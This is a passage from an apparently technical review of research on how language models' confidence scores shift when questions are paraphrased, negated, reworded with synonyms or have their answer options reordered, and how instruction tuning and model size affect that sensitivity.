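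| 4 | 3% | 0.175 | 0.201 |

Four rounds of averaging almost eliminated paraphrase failures without making the model itself more consistent. If the paraphrasing step always rewords a given question the same way, the forecast after the fourth round is a weighted average of the log odds for five successive wordings, with weights of 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16. The forecast for the next paraphrase uses four of the same wordings, so the two forecasts are bound to be similar.

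Reconciling paraphrases lowered the Brier score by about 5%. Nearly all of that improvement came in the first round, as one might expect from averaging over paraphrases. Reconciling negations made the forecasts more consistent but less accurate. When the researchers applied both procedures for four rounds, only 2% of paraphrase pairs failed, but the Brier score rose to 0.202. They conclude that enforcing consistency did not reliably improve accuracy.

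The benefit did not reliably extend to other tests. After four rounds on paraphrases, the failure rate on negations was 44%, up from 43%, although the average violation was smaller. The failure rate on the conditional-probability test rose from 88% to 95%.

### Newer forecasting models

Later paraphrase tests of event forecasts are rare, and none appears to cover a frontier model from 2026. The closest successor is *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025), in which Chandak, Goel and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, on about 52,000 forecasting questions generated from news articles and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The training rewarded accuracy and well-judged probabilities. They then ran the model on the earlier study's questions about events up to 2028.

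Training lowered the average profit-based score for paraphrases from 0.030 to 0.020. Because the score grows with the square of the gap, this one-third drop corresponds to gaps about 18% smaller, close to the 17% fall in the second score. GPT-4o averaged 0.014 on these questions in 2024, so even the trained model was less consistent than an older, larger one. Negation consistency worsened, with the average score rising from 0.043 to 0.063. Chandak and colleagues report no repeat baseline for these results, so training may have reduced random variation as well as sensitivity to wording.

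Two other studies are more optimistic, but neither measured the same thing. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that calibration stayed stable when the prompt or the method of obtaining probabilities changed, and describes this ability as largely mature in most models. However, calibration can stay stable even when the probabilities for individual questions shift. *KairosAgent* (2026) uses written descriptions of a curve's shape to help forecast numerical series, such as air quality. Paraphrasing the descriptions changed the mean squared error by at most 0.002, from starting values of 0.429 and 0.583. The result is encouraging for a system that reads text and predicts numbers, but it doesn't involve probabilities of events.

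In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1, a larger and much newer model, with web search on 1,587 questions from prediction markets and public datasets. They asked about each event and its opposite separately. Subtracting the forecast for the opposite from 1 gives a second forecast for the original event, much as a paraphrase would. The mean squared difference between the two forecasts for the original event was 0.047, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.22. Large errors weigh heavily in this figure, but it shows that the model was still substantially inconsistent.

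Wording was not the only cause of the disagreement. Each forecast involved its own web search, so the two forecasts in a pair could draw on different articles. Averaging ten runs of each question reduced violations by 42% across sets of events whose probabilities should add up to 1, including these pairs. If random variation were the only cause, the reduction should have been at least two-thirds. Some of the disagreement was therefore random, but some depended on which version of the question the model received.

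Yuan and colleagues also had more success at reconciling forecasts. They trained a second model to read the forecasts for related questions, along with the reasoning behind them, and then revise each forecast. This lowered the squared difference between a forecast and its negation by 89% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%, compared with only 2.7% without the reasoning. The reasoning may help by showing which forecast has better evidence. If one forecast rests on a recent poll and the other on an old one, the model can favour the first instead of averaging the two. The study didn't include paraphrases, which may benefit less because two wordings of one question often lead to much the same evidence.

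## Synonym swaps and changes of order

A paraphrase usually changes many words at once, so it is hard to trace a shift in confidence to any one of them. Swapping one word for a synonym, or moving an answer option, is a smaller edit, so the cause of a shift is clearer. Small edits are also easy to produce in large numbers, so the results depend heavily on which ones researchers report. Edits selected because they moved the confidence score show how much it can change, but estimating the usual change takes a random sample of edits.

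### Synonyms selected to lower stated confidence

*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) studied edits selected because they lowered verbalized confidence. The main experiment used Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo, which newer models have since replaced. It covered 200 questions from each of three datasets: TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MedMCQA (medical exams) and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that combine several facts). An automatic score checked that each edited question stayed similar to the original, but this doesn't guarantee that the meaning stayed the same.

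After synonym swaps, the model's stated confidence fell on 29.3% of the questions, by a mean of 18.5 percentage points. The mean fall over all the questions was 5.8 points. The model also changed its answer on 22.2% of the questions it had originally answered correctly and on 34.9% of those it had answered incorrectly.

These figures are averages over four methods of prompting for confidence, which gave very different results. The table shows each method's average over the two models and three datasets.

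| What the model had to give | Mean confidence before | Questions with a fall | Mean fall on those questions | Mean fall overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An answer and a confidence score | 84% | 9.8% | 22.9 points | 3.5 points |
| Reasoning, then both | 92% | 12.4% | 15.7 points | 2.0 points |
| A score for each step, then an overall score | 70% | 52.6% | 21.9 points | 11.7 points |
| Several sampled replies, averaged | 91% | 42.5% | 13.3 points | 5.9 points |

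Scoring each step produced lower initial confidence, so fewer scores were stuck near the top of the scale. In the last row, some of the falls may be random variation that the selection picked up, because sampled replies vary even when the prompt stays the same. Most of the 3.5-point fall in the first row comes from Llama on StrategyQA, where mean confidence dropped from 43.2% to 26.6%. The other five combinations fell by 1.6 points or less.

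Obadinma and Zhu also tested Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o, but with edits that combined synonym swaps with typos, reordered words or deleted words. Mean confidence fell by 4.2 to 6.6 points, close to the result for the smaller models, although deleting a word can change a question's meaning.

### Why a worst case says little about typical wording

If researchers pick the edit that gives the lowest confidence, they can find a fall even when the edits have no systematic effect. Suppose that 20 synonym swaps each move a score up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 0.03. A swap picked at random will change the score by about 0.024 on average, but the lowest of the 20 scores will be about 0.056 below the original. With 200 swaps, the lowest will be about 0.082 below. The worst case therefore depends on the number of edits tried as well as on the model.

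Obadinma and Zhu also tested sentences that other researchers had altered to cause wrong answers rather than to lower confidence. The edits reduced accuracy, but stated confidence dropped by at most 5% compared with the original sentences.

They also paraphrased prompts for Llama-3-8B, without choosing the paraphrases for their effect on confidence. The stated score changed on 34% to 92% of the questions, depending on the dataset and the type of prompt. The mean score changed by less than 8 points in eight of the nine combinations of dataset and prompt type, and rose by 24.8 points in the ninth. These percentages can't be compared with the 29.3% for synonyms, because they count rises as well as falls and a paraphrase changes more words. Still, ordinary rewording often changed this model's scores, in both directions.

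A small average change can also mean that the confidence score hardly depends on the question. When Obadinma and Zhu deleted words from the questions one by one, mean stated confidence stayed within 15% of its original level even after most of the words were gone. The answers changed more often as more words were deleted.

### Synonyms in the answer

Token-probability confidence can change much more when a synonym is swapped into the answer. In the driving-test example from Jiang and colleagues, replacing "devoted" with "dedicated" raised the probability of the correct option from 0.04 to 0.94. Two nouns with the same basic meaning fell in between, "dedication" at 0.39 and "commitment" at 0.11. The four figures add up to 1.48, so they can't all come from one distribution. Each is probably the probability of that wording when the only other options are the two wrong ones, "excited" and "careless".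 This is a single example from 2020, chosen to illustrate the problem.

In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) tested the effect across whole benchmarks. They had Claude write up to five alternative wordings of every answer option and calculated how probable each wording was. Their method, ParaEval, scores each option by its most probable wording and picks the option with the highest score.

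In one example, a model with 1 billion parameters answered a multiple-choice question about ecological relationships. It gave the correct option, "parasite-host", a probability of 0.015, lower than the 0.027 it gave "mutualism". The alternative wording "parasitism" had a probability of 0.61. As a share of the total probability of the four options, the model's confidence in the correct answer rises from 0.24 to 0.93 with this wording.

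Using more probable wording can also lower confidence in a correct answer. On a question about speed, the correct option "They slow down" had a share of 0.78. When every option was reworded in its most probable form, the correct option "Their speed decreases" had 0.40 and the wrong option "Their speed increases" had 0.45. The original wrong option, "They speed up", may have scored lower partly because its wording was less probable under the model.

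The researchers repeated the test on four open models with 70 to 120 billion parameters. The table shows accuracy on the English version of ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions.

| Model | Original wording | Best wording for the correct option only | Best wording for every option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.2% | 72.4% | 66.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 65.8% | 71.8% | 66.2% |
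| GPT-OSS 120B | 57.4% | 66.4% | 57.9% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 66.5% | 73.5% | 67.1% |

The middle column shows a best case, because the correct option gets up to six chances to score well while each wrong option gets one, so accuracy cannot fall. When every option had the same number of chances, accuracy rose by only 0.3 to 0.6 points.

On ARC-Easy, an easier set, choosing the best wording for every option changed whether the 1-billion-parameter English model was right on roughly one question in ten. It corrected 102 wrong answers but made 149 right answers wrong, so accuracy fell by 1.9 points. Janeiro and colleagues measured accuracy rather than confidence shifts, but the model's choice can only change if the relative probabilities of the options change.

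### Is the sensitivity an artefact of scoring?

Janeiro and colleagues argue that scoring one fixed string measures both whether a model has learned the answer and whether it would use that wording. To separate the two, they trained two small English models on the same documents, one on the original text and the other on a version translated into Spanish and back. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description, the models scored 44.5% and 40.1% with the standard method, and 41.5% and 42.7% with the best wording for every option. On ARC-Easy, the gap between the models shrank from 2.3 points to 0.1.

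This is good evidence that much of the original gap came from wording. The control is imperfect, because translation can lose facts as well as change words, and on HellaSwag the gap reversed instead of closing.

Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gives a hypothetical example of how the artefact arises. A model gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15 under one prompt, then 0.20 and 0.40 under an equivalent prompt. Each phrase's probability changes by 0.25, but if both phrases mean that the patient needs urgent attention, the probability of that meaning is 0.60 under both prompts.

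The objection is strongest for sequence likelihood, which is the probability of one exact string. A low value for "parasite-host" correctly reflects how rarely the model would write those words there. Software that treats this value as confidence can still fail users by withholding a correct answer. The objection is much weaker for sampled confidence, which groups replies by meaning, and for stated confidence. It also can't explain the shifts in the medical study, which scored the same five letters under every wording of a question.

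When a model answers with an option letter, a space usually separates "Answer:" from the letter, and a program can tokenize the space together with the letter or separately. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that this choice affected results more than shuffling the options did.

Some of ParaEval's rewordings may also give the model an extra clue. In a question about identifying minerals, "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile" became "Streak test", and its log probability rose from −28.9 to −10.6. The new wording names a standard procedure for identifying minerals, which the original only described. Two of the researchers checked 20 English paraphrases and accepted 19, but a sample that small could easily miss problems like this.

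### The order of the evidence

Dixon also tested whether a model's probabilities depend on where the evidence appears in the prompt. The test used artificial scenarios whose evidence implied exact probabilities for three possible states, so the right answers were known in advance. Dixon converted the model's token probabilities into estimates for the three states, then changed the presentation of 24 scenarios and measured each one twice. An estimate passed if it stayed within a preset margin, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for two identical sets of probabilities and grows as they differ.

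| Change to the prompt | GPT-4.1-mini | "GPT-4.0-mini" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paraphrase | 93.8% within the margin | 100% within the margin |
| Evidence placed before the definitions of the states | 70.8% | 81.3% |

The 93.8% and 100% therefore come from two different models. The second is probably GPT-4o mini, judging by its version date. Each model had 48 measurements, so paraphrasing pushed three of the first model's estimates outside the margin and none of the second's. Moving the evidence pushed out 14 of the first model's estimates and nine of the second's. These counts don't show how far the estimates moved.

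Random variation probably explains little of this. In the main part of the study, which measured each scenario five times, differences between repeats made up less than 2% of the squared error for both models. A more likely cause is that language models process text from left to right. If the evidence comes first, the model processes it before reading the definitions of the states that the evidence is supposed to distinguish.

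The experiment moved the evidence as a block rather than shuffling individual items, so it did not test whether the first or last item gets more weight. In a smaller test with 12 scenarios, Dixon measured the effect of other edits by total variation, the amount of probability that moves from some responses to others. An irrelevant administrative sentence moved 0.047 for one model and 0.072 for the other. Evidence that contradicted the original, which should change the responses, moved 0.174 and 0.258.

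### The order of the answer options

Most studies of option order count changed answers. *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions* (2026) also reports total variation, the amount of probability that moves from some options to others. It tests four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters that answer questions about images. On two datasets, reordering the options moved an average of 0.046 to 0.109 of the probability and changed 5% to 13% of the answers.

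The same study shows a large gap between the average and the worst case. On a set of satellite images, five random orders changed an average of 24.4% of the answers, but at least one of the five changed the answer to 47% of the questions. *LightDecision-1* (2026), another study of visual models, rotated the options on 48 questions and reports that the largest change in any option's probability was 0.63. That figure describes the single most extreme case among several models.

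Larger text models' results change less when answer options are reordered. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) shuffled the options in 1,037 practice questions for the American law school admission test. The results changed on 0.5% to 6.2% of the questions for frontier models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and on 25% to 30% for small models. The study attributes the small models' changes to randomness because gains and losses were about equal, but a model that favours the letter A would also gain and lose about equally if the correct answers were spread evenly over the letters. Asking the same questions again in the original order would have shown whether the changes were random.

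A model's overall preference for a position can be small. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), which randomised the order of five options, a Claude model chose the first option in 22.1% of 29,580 answers instead of the expected 20%. This overall rate doesn't measure how many individual answers would have changed if the options had been in a different order.

Option order also affects stated confidence, and how much depends on how the model was trained. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to state the confidence that a probe estimated from their internal activations. On multiple-choice questions with shuffled options, these models' stated confidence depended half as much on the order as that of models trained on the share of their sampled answers that were correct.

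One explanation for order effects is that a model combines its assessment of each option's content with a general bias towards certain letters. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) describes a correction method based on this idea. Suppose a model's bias favours C over A by 28 to 22, and this ratio multiplies the odds based on content. The table shows the model's confidence in one of two plausible options when that option is labelled A and its rival C, and when the labels are swapped.

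| Confidence from content alone | Labelled A | Labelled C | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.005 |

The same preference for an option's position has a large effect on an uncertain answer and almost none on a confident one. This fits a result that *Bits or permutations?* attributes to Tamba, who tried every option order on four commercial models. Position bias was detectable only when accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Strong models may therefore have a position preference on easy questions that the test can't detect.

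Researchers can reduce the effect of option order by balancing the positions of the options. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) asked each four-option question four times, so that each option appeared once in each position, and averaged the probabilities.

### When order carries information

Some shifts in confidence after a change of order are reasonable because the new order changes the meaning. "None of the above" makes no sense at the top of a list, and "both A and B" refers to different answers after a shuffle. In a medical history, "fever, then a rash" can suggest a different illness from "a rash, then fever". Even a list without dates may imply a sequence, and people often put what they consider most important first.

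Position can also be weak evidence about which option is correct. If test writers place the right answer at C more often than at A, a model that has learned this pattern should give C slightly more probability. The 28-to-22 preference in the table would then make the model's forecasts more accurate on real exams. The preference becomes an error when a researcher shuffles the options at random, but the model cannot detect the shuffling unless the prompt mentions it.

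This defence covers only small shifts. In the table, moving an option from A to C multiplies its odds by about 1.6. A change of 0.63 in an option's probability, the extreme case in *LightDecision-1*, requires the odds to change by a factor of at least 19, and no plausible habit of test writers would justify that. The defence also doesn't apply to Dixon's result, because the correct probabilities in those scenarios depend only on the evidence, not on whether the definitions come before or after it.

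## Model size and instruction tuning within model families

Two models usually differ in several ways, including size, training data and release date, so comparing them rarely shows why one model's confidence changes less when a question is reworded. A cleaner test uses the same rewordings on models from one family. It can compare a small model with a larger one, or a base model, which only continues text, with a version tuned to follow instructions. Xia and colleagues found that larger models were slightly steadier on average, while Matta and colleagues found no consistent advantage for larger models among the nine they tested. Comparisons within families also disagree, partly because few of them measure the same quantity.

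### How POSIX works

The best-known measure for such comparisons is the prompt sensitivity index that Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024) introduced in *POSIX*. It measures how much the probability of a response changes when an equivalent prompt replaces the one that produced it. The calculation has four steps:

1. Give the model N equivalent prompts, x₁ to x_N, and record its response to each, y₁ to y_N.
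2. Calculate the log-likelihood of each response under its own prompt and under every other prompt.
3. Take the absolute difference between the two log-likelihoods and divide it by L, the number of tokens in the response.
4. Average the results over all N(N − 1) combinations of a response and a replacement prompt.

As a formula, with the sum running over every i and j:

ψ = 1 / (N(N − 1)) × Σ (1 / L_j) × |log( P(y_j | x_i) / P(y_j | x_j) )|

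The index for a dataset is the average of ψ over its questions. Suppose a model answers B to one wording of a question and C to another, and each answer is one token long.

| Response | Probability under wording 1 | Probability under wording 2 | Absolute log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, the reply to wording 1 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.288 |
| C, the reply to wording 2 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.511 |

The average score is 0.40. Since e^0.40 is about 1.5, swapping one wording for another typically multiplies or divides the probability of a response by 1.5. The score doesn't take correctness into account, so a model that gives the same wrong answer with the same probability for every wording gets a perfect 0.

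POSIX is closely related to token-probability confidence, because dividing a log-likelihood by the number of tokens gives the logarithm of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which Kim and Kang used as a confidence score. But POSIX compares probabilities by their ratio, while a confidence shift is the difference between them. A fall from 0.90 to 0.60 and a fall from 0.03 to 0.02 both add 0.405 to the index, although the first is a shift of 0.30 and the second a shift of 0.01. The index also combines changes in the answer with changes in confidence.

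### Released models from 2023 and 2024

Chatterjee and colleagues applied the index to models that newer ones have long since replaced, so the results are mainly of historical interest. They used exam questions from MMLU and 5,000 open-ended requests from the Alpaca collection. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote 20 paraphrases of each prompt. The table shows the index for these paraphrases.

| Model | MMLU, base | MMLU, tuned | Alpaca, base | Alpaca, tuned |
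|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.160 | 0.135 | 0.252 | 0.660 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.225 | 0.592 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.110 | 0.134 | 0.249 | 0.413 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.108 | 0.126 | 0.242 | 0.296 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.189 | 0.831 | 0.281 | 0.633 |

The tuned version was more sensitive in nine of the ten comparisons, although the difference for Llama 2 13B on MMLU was negligible. On Alpaca, paraphrasing typically changed the probability of each response token by a factor of 1.3 for the base Llama 2 7B and 1.9 for the tuned version.

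The researchers also varied the template around the question, for example by writing "Question:" instead of "Q:". The pattern was then almost the reverse, with the tuned version having the lower index in eight of ten comparisons. A tuned model can therefore be steadier than its base model when the template changes, even if it is less steady when the question is reworded.

Some of the base models' sensitivity on MMLU probably arose because the prompt didn't show what kind of reply was expected. Adding one worked example before the question lowered the paraphrase index of Llama 2 7B from 0.160 to 0.035 for the base version and from 0.135 to 0.064 for the tuned one. With the example, the base version became less sensitive than the tuned one.

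Developers had trained the tuned versions both to follow instructions and to produce replies that people prefer. To isolate the effect of instruction training, Chatterjee and colleagues tuned two base models only on FLAN, a large collection of tasks written as instructions. They conclude that the released chat versions are mostly less sensitive than the FLAN versions, except when the template changes on MMLU. Their figures show another large exception on Alpaca paraphrases, where the FLAN version of Llama 2 7B had an index of 0.267, close to the base model's 0.252 and far below the chat version's 0.660. Learning to follow instructions therefore doesn't have to make a model more sensitive to paraphrase, and most of the increase in the chat version must come from other training or other data.

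Model size had no consistent effect either. Llama 2 was less sensitive to paraphrase at 13 billion parameters than at 7 billion, in both versions and on both datasets. OLMo was more sensitive at 7 billion parameters than at 1 billion, with its index rising from 0.102 to 0.189 on MMLU and from 0.185 to 0.281 on Alpaca.

### Tuning the same base model in different ways

Comparing released pairs of base and instruction-tuned models doesn't show which part of the training made the difference. To avoid this problem, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) did the tuning themselves in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*. They tuned five base models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on each of three datasets of 1,000 to 150,000 examples. Conventional instruction tuning trains the model to predict only the response tokens. The researchers compared this with 34 other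 weightings of prompt and response tokens, then measured POSIX on 5,000 Alpaca prompts with a mixture of rewordings, spelling errors and format changes.

Conventional tuning often made a model more sensitive than its base model, as it did with Llama-3-8B on all three datasets. Giving less weight to the response tokens consistently reduced sensitivity.

The researchers emphasise that conventional tuning gave the lowest sensitivity in only one of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because with 35 weightings to choose from, an average one would be expected to come first in fewer than one of 15 cases. The comparison with the base models and the steady effect of the response weight are more convincing. The test prompts came from one of the three training datasets, so models tuned on that dataset had probably seen the original wordings but not the variants.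 This can't explain the result for Llama-3-8B on the other two datasets.

### Internal measures favour tuned models

Two studies from 2026 examined the models' internal computations and reached a more favourable conclusion about instruction tuning. As a model processes a prompt, each layer updates a list of numbers called the residual stream. The model compares the final version with a stored direction for every possible next token, and a closer match gives that token a higher logit.

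Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, compared eight base models with their tuned versions. The prompts were 14 questions in 16 versions each, which differed in paraphrase, wording of the answer constraint, output format and the presence of irrelevant text. Guda measured how far paraphrasing moved the residual stream along the few directions in which the prompts differed most, using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

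Instruction tuning made the models' internal states depend less on how a prompt was worded and more on what it asked. The effect of paraphrasing reached 0.26 in the base models but never exceeded 0.063 in the tuned ones, while the separation between different questions rose from 0.47–1.35 to 1.55–1.91.

That is good evidence about internal states, but it comes from only three of the eight pairs. Only Gemma 27B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 72B were sensitive to paraphrase before tuning, and even 0.26 is a small effect by the usual standards. The result is also little evidence about confidence. Before measuring the effect, Guda removed the part of the residual stream that points towards the predicted token, which sets the token's logit. A paraphrase could change the model's confidence through that part without affecting the measurement.

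In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 50 open models by changing the template while keeping the question the same. They found that tuned versions were less sensitive than base versions and larger models were less sensitive than smaller ones. The finding on tuning agrees with most of the template results from 2024.

Their method splits the log odds of the correct answer into contributions from combinations of words. In a question about which animal does not lay eggs, "lay" and "eggs" make a joint contribution that neither makes alone. The researchers calculated every contribution under two templates, rescaled the contributions to a common range, and averaged the relative changes. If tuning multiplied all of a model's contributions by three, its probabilities would become far more extreme, but this measure of sensitivity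 would stay the same. A measure based on probabilities, such as POSIX, could change considerably.

### Qwen3 at three sizes

The clearest size trend comes from *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (Choi, 2026), which measures performance, not confidence. Choi gave Qwen3 models a search query and 100 candidate passages, and ranked the passages by how much more likely the model was to output the label "Relevant" than "Irrelevant". Each ranking is scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores when relevant passages appear near the top. Sensitivity is the standard deviation of this score across ten paraphrases of the instruction.

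Choi then tuned each model on the task, keeping the instruction fixed throughout training. One version of the training used a short instruction, and the other used a longer one that defined relevance in detail. None of the ten test paraphrases matched either instruction exactly.

| Qwen3 size | Mean ranking quality before tuning | Sensitivity before | After tuning, short instruction | After tuning, detailed instruction |
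|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 0.375 | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 |
| 4 billion | 0.638 | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 |
| 8 billion | 0.710 | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 |

Before task-specific tuning, the smallest model was about seven times as sensitive as the largest. Its ranking quality ranged from 0.200 under one instruction to 0.475 under another. All three models had already received instruction tuning, so "before tuning" doesn't mean a base model. The last two columns show the effect of further training for one task.

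This extra training clearly reduced sensitivity at the two smaller sizes. At 8 billion parameters, sensitivity fell with the short training instruction and rose with the detailed one, but neither change is distinguishable from zero. The difference between the two results is distinguishable from zero, at 0.0103 (95% confidence interval 0.0021 to 0.0173), so the choice of instruction affected the model's sensitivity at this size.

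A model could pass this test even if its confidence shifted a great deal. If a paraphrase added 1 to the log odds of "Relevant" for every passage, a passage with a probability of 0.50 would move to 0.73, but the passages would stay in the same order, so the measured performance would not change.

### KL divergence between paraphrases

*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci, 2025) compared the probabilities of all the answer options instead of only the chosen one. The models classified sentences from medical abstracts as describing a direct cause, a conditional cause, a correlation or no relationship. GPT-4o-mini wrote five paraphrases of each sentence.

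The researchers measured the change between wordings by KL divergence, which is the sum of p × log(p / q) over the options, where p is an option's probability under one wording and q is its probability under another. It is 0 when the two distributions match and has no upper limit. The table also shows rank correlation and entropy. Rank correlation is 1 if the options stay in the same order. Entropy is 1.39 when all four options are equally likely and 0 when one option has all the probability. The ranges in the table cover the study's two sets of sentences.

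| Model | KL divergence | Rank correlation | Mean entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B (base) | 0.09–0.11 | −0.01 to 0.00 | 1.34 |
| Pythia 7B (base) | 0.13 | −0.01 to 0.00 | 1.32 |
| Pythia 12B (base) | 0.14 | −0.01 to 0.00 | 1.32 |
| GPT-J 6B (base) | 0.09 | 0.10–0.11 | 1.35 |
| Dolly 7B (tuned) | 1.05–1.14 | 0.02–0.04 | 0.91 |
| Dolly 12B (tuned) | 2.38–2.48 | 0.02–0.03 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 7B (described as tuned) | 0.53–0.60 | 0.73–0.77 | 0.29 |

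Dolly is a tuned version of Pythia, so these models form two matched pairs. Dolly's divergence was about nine times Pythia's at 7 billion parameters and 17 times at 12 billion. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues conclude that the base models were relatively stable and the tuned ones more sensitive to paraphrase.

The other two columns undermine that conclusion. The base models had low divergence because they gave all four options nearly the same probability under every wording, and the ranking of the options changed almost at random from one wording to the next. Suppose a model gives the options probabilities of 0.31, 0.25, 0.23 and 0.21, and a paraphrase reverses their ranking. The answer changes, but the divergence is only 0.04. A more confident model that moves from 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 to 0.80, 0.18, 0.01 and 0.01 keeps its answer but has a divergence of 0.16.

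Of the seven models, only Qwen kept its options in roughly the same order, so it was the most stable by that measure. The study included no base version of Qwen, and the model's label, "qwen-7b-base", conflicts with its description as instruction-tuned. The Dolly models were unstable on both measures.

The researchers shuffled the answer options as well as paraphrasing the questions, so the shuffling may have caused some of the instability. The models were also mostly guessing. Chance accuracy was 25%, and only Qwen did noticeably better, at 33%.

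### Why the findings conflict

Tuning often concentrates a model's probability on fewer answers, which can change the size of a confidence shift even if the model's underlying preferences react to wording as before. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) calculates the exact probabilities when models pick a number and measures how far they are from an even spread, which scores 0. For Qwen2.5 7B, the distance was 0.110 in the base model and 0.784 in the tuned one. In another pair, the base model's most likely number had a probability of 0.178, while the tuned model gave a different number a probability of 0.993. *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) likewise finds that instruction-tuned models produce a narrower range of responses than base models in every family it tests.

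A hypothetical choice between options A and B shows why sharper probabilities can make the shift in confidence between wordings larger or smaller. In the middle column of the table, the log odds of A are 0.4 under one wording and 0.2 under another, so A is more likely under both. In the last column, they are 0.2 and −0.2, so B is more likely under the second wording. The lower rows multiply these log odds by 10 and by 20.

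| Log odds multiplied by | Probability of A when A leads under both wordings | Probability of A when the lead changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 and 0.55 (shift 0.05) | 0.55 and 0.45 (shift 0.10) |
| 10 | 0.98 and 0.88 (shift 0.10) | 0.88 and 0.12 (shift 0.76) |
| 20 | 1.00 and 0.98 (shift 0.02) | 0.98 and 0.02 (shift 0.96) |

When rewording changes which answer leads, sharpening turns a small shift in confidence into a much larger one. If the same answer stays ahead, increasing the sharpening first enlarges the shift, then shrinks it as both scores approach 1. Tuning could therefore make a model look steadier on easy questions, where one answer is well ahead, and less steady on hard ones.

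Sharpening is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In a 2025 experiment, Chatterjee and colleagues found that conventional tuning hardly changed the average probability of the reference responses in one training dataset, except for Mistral. However, POSIX scores a model's own replies, and a model can become more certain of those without giving more probability to replies someone else wrote.

The choice of quantity matters too, because a steadier internal state doesn't guarantee a steadier probability. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, connect the two with an approximate upper limit:

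change in log probability ≤ gradient × distance

The distance is how far apart the two prompts are in the model's internal representation, and the gradient is how strongly the log probability responds to movement there. If tuning halved the distance but tripled the gradient, the limit would rise by half. Paraphrases could then move tuned models less, as Guda found, even in the same models where POSIX rises. The approximation is reliable only for small distances. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70, so the inequality is more useful for explaining the conflict than for predicting a particular shift.

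The method of reading an answer can also change whether tuning raises or lowers sensitivity. In a second task, Choi had Qwen3-8B judge whether products matched a search. When the model wrote its answer freely, tuning raised sensitivity from 0.0121 to 0.0141 or 0.0171, depending on the training instruction. When Choi instead chose the label with the higher likelihood, tuning with one instruction lowered sensitivity from 0.0136 to 0.0119, and tuning with the other raised it to 0.0138. The model followed the required format more than 99% of the time, so invalid answers don't explain the discrepancy. The differences are small, however, and Choi reports confidence intervals only for the passage-ranking task.

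The training data used for instruction tuning varies widely. FLAN contains many multiple-choice questions in varied templates, and Chatterjee and colleagues suggest this is why their FLAN version of Llama 2 7B was much less sensitive to template changes on MMLU. Its sensitivity index was 0.229, compared with 1.120 for the base model and 0.809 for the chat version. The FLAN version had no such advantage on paraphrased MMLU questions, where it scored 0.163 and the base model 0.160.

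## Whether calibration holds from one wording to the next

A developer who has checked that a model's confidence scores are calibrated will want them to stay calibrated when users phrase their questions differently. The shifts measured so far don't show whether they do, because each shift is for a single question, and calibration has to be measured across a group of answers.

### Identical calibration from different scores

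Suppose a model answers 100 questions under two wordings and gets the same 80 right both times. Under each wording, it assigns a confidence of 0.9 to half of the questions and 0.7 to the rest, but the halves differ between wordings.

| Score under A | Score under B | Questions | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 25 | 23 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 25 | 22 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 25 | 22 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 25 | 13 |

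Under wording A, the model gives 50 questions a confidence of 0.9 and gets 23 + 22 = 45 of them right, or 90%. It gives the other 50 a confidence of 0.7 and gets 22 + 13 = 35 right, or 70%. Wording B has the same totals, so both calibration curves lie on the diagonal and both have an ECE of zero. The Brier score (0.15) and the AUROC (0.66) are also the same. Yet the model's confidence changes by 0.2 on half of the questions, and software with a threshold of 0.8 would treat those questions differently under the two wordings.

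The two sets of scores are uncorrelated. Of the 50 questions that score 0.9 under A, 25 also score 0.9 under B, as do 25 of the 50 that score 0.7 under A. The second wording still adds information, because the model is right on 92% of the questions that score 0.9 under both wordings and only 52% of those that score 0.7 under both. Neither curve shows this, since calibration only requires each score to match the average accuracy of the answers that receive it.

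### Ranking, average calibration and single scores

A claim that confidence is "robust to paraphrase" can refer to any of these properties:

- **Stable ranking:** the score separates right answers from wrong ones equally well under each wording. Researchers check this by comparing the AUROC or a similar measure across sets of paraphrases.
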